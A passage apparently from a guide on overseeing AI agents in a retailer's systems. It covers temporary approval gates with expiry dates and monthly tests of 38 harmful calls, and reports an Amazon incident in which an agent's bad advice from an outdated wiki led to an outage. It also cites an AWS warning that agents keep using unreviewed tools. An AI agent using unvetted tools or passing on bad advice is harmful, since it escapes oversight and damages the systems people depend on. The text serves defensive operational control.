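| Order database | £300 | 10 | 30 |

If the team started with the largest daily loss, it would spend ten days on the order database while the other two waited. The expected loss would total £6,500, compared with £4,400 in the table's order. The estimates will be rough, but they are good enough to show that a one-day job shouldn't wait behind a ten-day one.

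A temporary gate needs an end date and a named replacement. According to NDTV, after a series of outages, Amazon's retail business announced a 90-day reset in an internal document in March 2026. The plan included temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems while the company invested in more durable solutions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon disputed parts of the coverage. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and said that only one of the incidents involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated wiki. A gate on the agent's tool calls might not have prevented this, because the engineer carried out the action, whereas a limit in the affected system would have applied to both the engineer and the agent.

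The clearest sign that a temporary gate has become permanent through neglect is that the systems behind it are no safer than when it was introduced. The retailer can check this with the 38 harmful test calls it wrote for its highest-rated systems. Once a month, it runs them in a safe copy with the gate switched off and counts how many the systems reject. If the count was nine in March and is still nine in June, the company has stopped using the time the gate provides to make the systems safer.

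Other signs in the gate's records are an end date that has moved twice, no identifiable person responsible for the lasting fix, and a growing list of exceptions with no additions to the list of protected systems. AWS warns that when companies keep tool registries as static documents and don't enforce them, agents continue to use unreviewed tools.

The retailer therefore sets an expiry date on each temporary rule. When the date passes, agents lose access to the system instead of having the restriction lifted. If the team has forgotten about the lasting fix, someone whose agent has stopped working will remind them.
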